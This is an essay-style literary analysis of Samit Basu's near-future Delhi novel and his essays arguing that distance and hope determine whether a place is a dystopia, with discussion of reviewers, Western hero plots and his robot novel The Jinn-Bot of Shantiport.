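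Indi had signed only to save his career, but for Avi it was "one of the easiest decisions he'd ever made". The sale happens before the story begins, and Basu is more interested in what Avi can no longer do. The children ask Avi to stop a slum demolition because they have seen him praise the chief minister's plans in a video he has never heard of. When they disappear after a protest, he gets drunk and posts an appeal for help finding them. The appeal comes down within a minute for violating copyright, and two celebrity streams call it a deepfake.

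This goes a step further than the novel, in which Basu imagined in 2020 a company that could make a performer appear to say anything. In 2026 the performer says something himself, and the public is told that it is fake. The smartatt has also changed a little. Avi's former girlfriend had illegally given the children the elite kind so that they could enter rich neighbourhoods and be safe for life. Their parents now think someone took the children because of the tattoos.

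## Dystopia, hope and the difference from Western stories about technology

When Wolfe wrote that *The City Inside* was "hardly the future at all", he was granting Basu's point that he hadn't conceived the novel as a dystopia. Few other reviewers granted it. Basu explained why he resisted the word in his newsletter essay of 2022, *When Is A Dystopia Just The Real World?*

### The distance argument

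Basu admits that if he had put his Delhi on an invented planet, readers would have called it a dystopia at once. It has no working democracy and little water, and it is "overrun by feral influencers and monkeys". But he lives in Delhi, and the place where people live is also where they have their romances and office comedies. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any definition of dystopia fits the present lives of most people. Outside parts of a few rich countries, and perhaps some islands with nothing worth taking, everyone lives in such a place or half an hour's drive from one.
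2. A dystopia needs an observer at a distance, who looks at a horrible system somewhere else, thinks it could happen at home, and feels guilty about being relieved that it hasn't yet.
3. The people who live there have no such distance. To them it's "just everyday life".
4. People who have hope and purpose aren't living in a dystopia, whatever it looks like from outside.

"Dystopia is a flag," he adds, borrowing from an Eddie Izzard routine in which the British claim India and ask the people living there whether they have a flag.

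The claim about definitions is too strong, since many definitions require a dystopia to be imaginary or much worse than the reader's own society. Even if the claim were true, the natural conclusion would be that most people live in dystopias. Basu avoids this conclusion by adding a condition, distance, that the usual definitions leave out. He supports it only by describing how people feel when they read about distant horrors. Those feelings explain very well why people enjoy dystopian fiction, but they are weaker evidence of which societies are dystopias.

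Basu had already given the idea to one of his characters. In a scene that Singh describes in her *Strange Horizons* review, young rebels from several countries meet as avatars in a virtual café. One of them, Omu-Ako of Ife, accuses rich nations of testing their strategies on poor countries and dumping their waste there. An American calling herself Olamina, after the heroine of Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower*, promises solidarity in dystopian times. The journalist Zaria Salam loses her temper and tells Olamina that "dystopia is pornographic," because people can enjoy being frightened by it while it happens to somebody else.

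Singh calls this the novel's thesis statement. Ong, in *A Needed Twist on Cyberpunk*, writes that it captures what frustrates her most about how people discuss science fiction and the future. It is a very effective rebuke to a well-meaning outsider, but Zaria doesn't mention hope, and she fears that those in the middle of it "may never learn to care in time". Basu added the hope when he made the argument under his own name.

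### When distance and hope disagree

Distance and hope are separate tests for dystopia, and they can conflict. Suppose a woman in Delhi has given up hope. She has no distance from her own life, so by the first test she isn't living in a dystopia, but she also has no hope to rule one out. Now suppose her neighbour is full of hope, and a reader in Boston is following the news from their street. The reader has the distance Basu requires to call it a dystopia, but the neighbour's hope is supposed to mean that it isn't one.

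Basu comes closest to choosing between the tests at the end of *An Immigration Advisory for Fictional Dystopias*, his satire for the website Gizmodo. He writes that "no place is a dystopia if you live in it", but adds a condition, "not if you keep hope alive". The best reading of him is probably that hope decides whether a place is a dystopia, and distance only explains why outsiders get it wrong.

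Basu's account of dystopia still has trouble with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Winston Smith knows that Oceania is horrible, and it would be horrible even if nobody watched from abroad. For much of the book he also places hope in the working-class majority, and it would be strange to say that Oceania became a dystopia only when his torturers destroyed that hope. If Basu replied that the distant observer is Orwell's reader, he would be describing a kind of fiction, and nothing would follow about how people in Delhi live.

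Oceania does suggest a better test for dystopia. It is so bad partly because the state can find out who still has hope and destroy that hope. A society might be dystopian for its own residents when it can do this reliably, whether or not it has reached a particular person yet. Basu's Delhi would then fall just short of dystopia. Joey's smartatt reads her stress hormones, but her "Real Thoughts" keep coming back, and DesiBryde and E-Klav keep working. This test would give Basu the answer he wants, based on the city itself and not just its people's mood.

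Basu writes that "you can't really see the place where you live as dystopian", but Singh, who teaches at the University of Delhi, says the city has dystopian features of its own. In the Strange Horizons conversation, Bhatia, who grew up there, mentions a mountain of rubbish that sometimes catches fire by itself. Subramanian, who was living in Delhi when she read the novel, rolled her eyes at details that seemed too obviously dystopian, then remembered that a version of them had happened recently.

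Perhaps they do have the distance Basu means, because it needn't be geographical. He puts the nearest dystopia half an hour's drive away, and Joey gets to Cyber Bazaar by metro. Comfortable people in an unequal city are partly observers of it. This is awkward for Basu, because his hopeful conclusion is largely about other people. He writes that the people of Delhi will outlast whatever happens, since they "have no choice" and "will always cling on to hope". Those people include the ones whose trauma he thought it exploitative to write from the inside in fiction, so he isn't well placed to vouch for their hope.

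### "Anti-dystopian" and "best-case scenario"

Basu was already calling *Chosen Spirits* a "near-future anti-dystopian Delhi novel" on his website when he announced the worldwide ebook, so the term wasn't a response to the American reviews. It describes how he wrote the book, trying to keep hope alive and keeping the worst disasters just out of the reader's sight.

Basu's phrase "best-case scenario", in the acknowledgements, is a forecast, by which he meant that the real future would probably be a lot worse. He uses the two phrases together in the essay to further guard against the dystopian label, although a best case can still be terrible.

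Mond gives the most helpful explanation of the phrase "best-case scenario". The novel has "all the trappings of a traditional dystopia", Mond writes, but the phrase sounds absurd only from "a narrow Western perspective". Mond compares the book with an India where the press is no longer free and a Facebook post criticising the ruling party can ruin someone's life. Against that background, Joey looks fairly lucky to still have a job and a family. Mond concludes that the book is an attempt to grapple with an inevitable future rather than a cautionary tale like most dystopian fiction.

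Mond is right about the forecast, which sounds odd mainly to people who expect things to stay as they are or improve. But Indian publications called the book dystopian too. Firstpost put "Dystopia is here" at the top of its interview. The magazine Open quoted Basu's denial but still wrote of an "indigenous dystopia". Platform introduced the novel as "a cautionary tale of a dystopian future", which Mond says it isn't. The reviewer for The Hindu accepted Basu's account of the best case and found that it "isn't very comforting".

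Scholars also called the novel dystopian. Mandal places it between Orwell's surveillance and Huxley's *Brave New World*, with clickbait in place of Huxley's drug. Shome (2022) argues in *Pandemic, Dystopian Fiction, and Increasing Inequalities* that a pandemic could erase marginalised people further unless comfortable people take a stronger stance. Although Shome calls the book dystopian, this argument is very close to Basu's own worry about people who look away.

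Mond's word "inevitable" is also hard to reconcile with hope. Bhatia, who wouldn't strictly call the novel dystopic, places Basu's phrase "best-case scenario" between hope and fear, where a writer shows what might be possible without promising that anyone will reach it. Bhatia's reading suits the unfinished ending better, but it is gentler than what Basu meant, since he had also told Jha that reality would be worse.

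Basu says he was confused when nearly every review of the novel's Indian edition called it dystopian. When his American publishers asked whether they could use the word, he "said yes easily", because he didn't think it mattered as long as readers could see the hope. He had cared enough about the label in 2020 to coin a rival term, but by 2022 he had an American edition to sell. He also uses the word in the name of his newsletter, Duck of Dystopia. In one essay he writes that people with hope aren't living in a dystopia, but later asks, "How does one find hope in dystopia?", which nobody could do by his own definition. He seems to have cared much more about the hope than about the definition.

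### Where Basu finds hope

Basu suggests that hope may come from the arts, from knowing that all regimes end, from other people (including dead or imaginary ones), or from a person's own capacity to cope and to organise small acts of resistance, though he then writes, "I don't know."

Some of this hope is limited, because it is mostly for people who haven't been born yet. All regimes end, but Joey's parents may not live to see the end of theirs, and Basu says that his characters' whole generation might not see the better future they are working for.

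Basu is more convincing about young people. The teenagers at the 2019-2020 protests left him "wondering what they will be", he told Den of Geek. A 15-year-old that winter would be 25, Joey's age, at the end of the decade. He told Jha that he expected that generation to be cleverer and less naive than his own, and both calmer and more anxious, as Joey certainly is. In 2023 he told Clarion West that Joey was his favourite character because he drew her from some of the best people he knows, who keep their empathy "inside systems that constantly try to subvert and erase them".

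The protesters in the novel lost, so this hope can't depend on winning. Subramanian sees a direct link between the revolutionary poetry that people quoted to each other that winter and what remains of resistance in the novel's Delhi. She suggests adding commitment to Bhatia's hope and fear. She points to the Mir poem at the front of the book, in which the poet still belongs to a looted and desolate city. Commitment may be the better word for what Basu describes, because people can be committed to a city without expecting it to improve, as many of the people he admires seem to be.

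### Rescue by technology, rescue by revolution

Basu discarded plots with the usual hackers and evil corporation. In *How to be a protagonist when you're not the Chosen One*, he recalls planning Joey and Rudra as "dashingly" nonconformist rebels who started a revolution, with some romance and action along the way. The more news he read, the more "vaguely exploitative" it felt to him to claim that a gadget or a single hero could save this part of the world.

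Basu objects to gadgets because in South Asia they serve oppression, exclusion and control at least as much as they serve opportunity and convenience. People who already have power usually decide what an invention is for, as Chopra does with the citizen rankings. Ong praises Basu for avoiding the plot about a big AI gone wrong. The problems in Basu's Delhi come from human error and greed.

Basu had two reasons for not writing a revolution. First, his characters couldn't bring one about. Indi daydreams about the poor rising up like a herd of zombies, but in Mandal's account Joey knows that the regime has prepared for every kind of insurrection. Second, Basu writes that power structures that have lasted for centuries have always found ways to reassert themselves and make inequality worse, so caste would survive the bankruptcy of any tech company.

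A partial cure is still worth having. An end to the vans full of murderers would matter a great deal to Joey's parents, even if the residents' association stayed as snobbish as ever. Basu doesn't really deny this. He writes that regime change "is often great", hopes that what follows isn't worse, and lists the fall of regimes among his reasons for hope. He objects to a story that ends there as if everything had been solved.

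### Moving to a fictional dystopia

In the Gizmodo satire, Basu writes as an official who rates famous fictional dystopias for would-be migrants. The official says people from the global north needn't apply, because they could only want to join the ruling elite. He is writing for people in the global south who are safe as long as they obey, and who spent the lockdown wondering whether to leave.

Many of the famous dystopias look like an improvement to these applicants. The World State of *Brave New World* is "Highly Recommended" for its well-fed citizens and excellent drugs. The technology company in Dave Eggers's *The Circle* gets a "Big Recommend", since the applicants have lived under corporate surveillance for years and "there was no recreation area in it". Even the London of *A Clockwork Orange* is worth considering, because its police might actually punish privileged young thugs. Migrants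 are advised to avoid the England of P. D. James's *The Children of Men*, which turns immigrants into indentured servants.

The praise for Huxley's World State is plainly a joke, since a drugged and contented public is roughly what Nikhil wants for India. The serious point is that much dystopian fiction frightens readers in rich countries by imagining in their own countries what has already happened elsewhere. The official describes Omar El Akkad's *American War* as "America treating itself like it treated other countries".

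The joke also counts against the distance argument in two ways. Oceania gets only a "Cautious Avoid", but the official drops the brochure tone and admits that it might really be worse than the regime at home. And the whole notice is written for readers who compare their own country with others and find their own frightening, so they can see it from outside without leaving.

### How Western is the hero?

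Basu talks about "this part of the world", and about people in places with working institutions who don't understand that saving the world takes know-how, but he seldom calls the plots he rejects Western. Mandal draws a sharper contrast between Joey and the lone male hero of many Western cyberpunk novels.

That contrast holds for one type of book but not for Western fiction as a whole. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, Winston Smith doesn't overthrow anyone. In Uncanny Magazine's *The Protagonist Problem*, the novelists Ada Palmer and Jo Walton criticise single-hero plots for reasons Basu would recognise. They argue that readers who learn that only special people change history may stop believing in voting and grassroots organising.

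Palmer and Walton also date the dominance of the single-protagonist formula to the 1990s. From the Second World War to the late 1980s, many bestsellers in English spread the action over a large cast. In Arthur Hailey's *Hotel* (1965), the reader briefly follows the thoughts of a desk clerk as he chooses a room for a couple. His choice affects who survives a later disaster, though he has no story of his own. If Palmer and Walton are right, the commercial convention Basu rejected was fairly recent.

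Indian science fiction has rescue stories too. Ganapathy Doré's *Artificial Intelligence in Indian Fiction* describes *En Iniya Iyanthira*, a Tamil novel that the engineer Rangarajan serialised in the 1980s under the pen name Sujatha. In the novel, set in an Indian surveillance state in 2021, revolutionaries trick a woman called Nila into a plot to kill the president, and a robot dog, Zeno, helps her discover that the president is a hologram. The rebels then make her president, but they are no more trustworthy than the regime, and their leader takes Zeno apart for protecting her. Sujatha was suspicious of revolutionaries some 30 years before Basu began his novel, but he let a clever machine save the heroine.

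The gap between readers is closing too. Basu told Den of Geek that the decline of democracy is now something "everyone in the world has to be concerned about". Wolfe found that much of Joey's world sounded "unsettlingly familiar to the rest of us". Oddly, the distance argument implies that Basu's Delhi should become less of a dystopia to Western readers as they lose their distance, even though nothing in it has improved.

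The Literary Hub headline ranks India's future as the most chilling, which makes that future seem distant again and encourages the kind of shiver that Zaria complains about.

### Robots as people

Basu has also written about artificial intelligence more directly, and in March 2021 he spoke on a panel about AI in Indian science fiction with the novelists S. B. Divya and Tanuj Solanki. The panel was part of an online workshop that Ahmedabad University ran with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to Ahmedabad University's *AI Narratives in India* (2021), the organisers asked whether Indian traditions lack stories about AI, and if so why; whether Indian science fiction draws on mythology; and what would make a science fiction about AI uniquely Indian. Ganapathy Doré confirms that the three novelists were a focus of the event, but doesn't report Basu's answers.

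His views are clearer in Reactor's *Why Do We Still Love Robots in Fiction* (2023), an essay he wrote while publishing a novel with robot heroes. He had turned down several projects that wanted his help in training AI to replace authors, and he complained of regimes and "techbros" planning to replace people with "incompetent AI". Yet he loved his own robots. He argues that readers love fictional robots mainly because storytellers turn them into people, and he thinks distance helps. Martha Wells's Murderbot is lovable as a space adventurer but would be much less so as a rival for a job. Distance has a similar effect in the dystopia essay, where it lets readers enjoy other people's misery.

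The novel was *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, a science fiction version of Aladdin. A ruthless clan and a billionaire dominate a city that may be sinking. Lina, the daughter of former revolutionaries, finds a machine that can grant three wishes by manipulating technology. Basu gave Lina the technological rescue he had refused his Delhi characters, and had her family argue about it.

Brett, in *Review of The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, quotes the argument between Lina and her mother, Zohra, over how to use the jinn-bot. Lina wants to use it at once on problems that humans have failed to solve for millennia. Zohra prefers small, safe changes. She points out that nobody knows what the machine wants, and that no technology can supply self-government. She blames the city's ruin on humanity's "surrender of its own agency to algorithms and oligarch-owned tech". Zohra sounds a lot like Basu in his essays,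 but he gives Lina a real case too, because Zohra's generation already had its revolution and the clan is still in charge.

Skiffy and Fanty's *756. Samit Basu (a.k.a. The Palimpsest)*, a podcast episode from December 2023, lists "the difficulties of writing about revolutionary change" among its topics. The phrase is the programme's own, but the novel shows one such difficulty: Lina could free every human in Shantiport without improving her brother Bador's position. Bador is a monkey-shaped robot her parents built, and he wants bots to have equal rights by law. Lina and Zohra love him but keep secrets from him, in case the clan captures him and reads his thoughts. The narrator, a small drone called Moku, can't see why Lina's impossible dream should matter more than Bador's.
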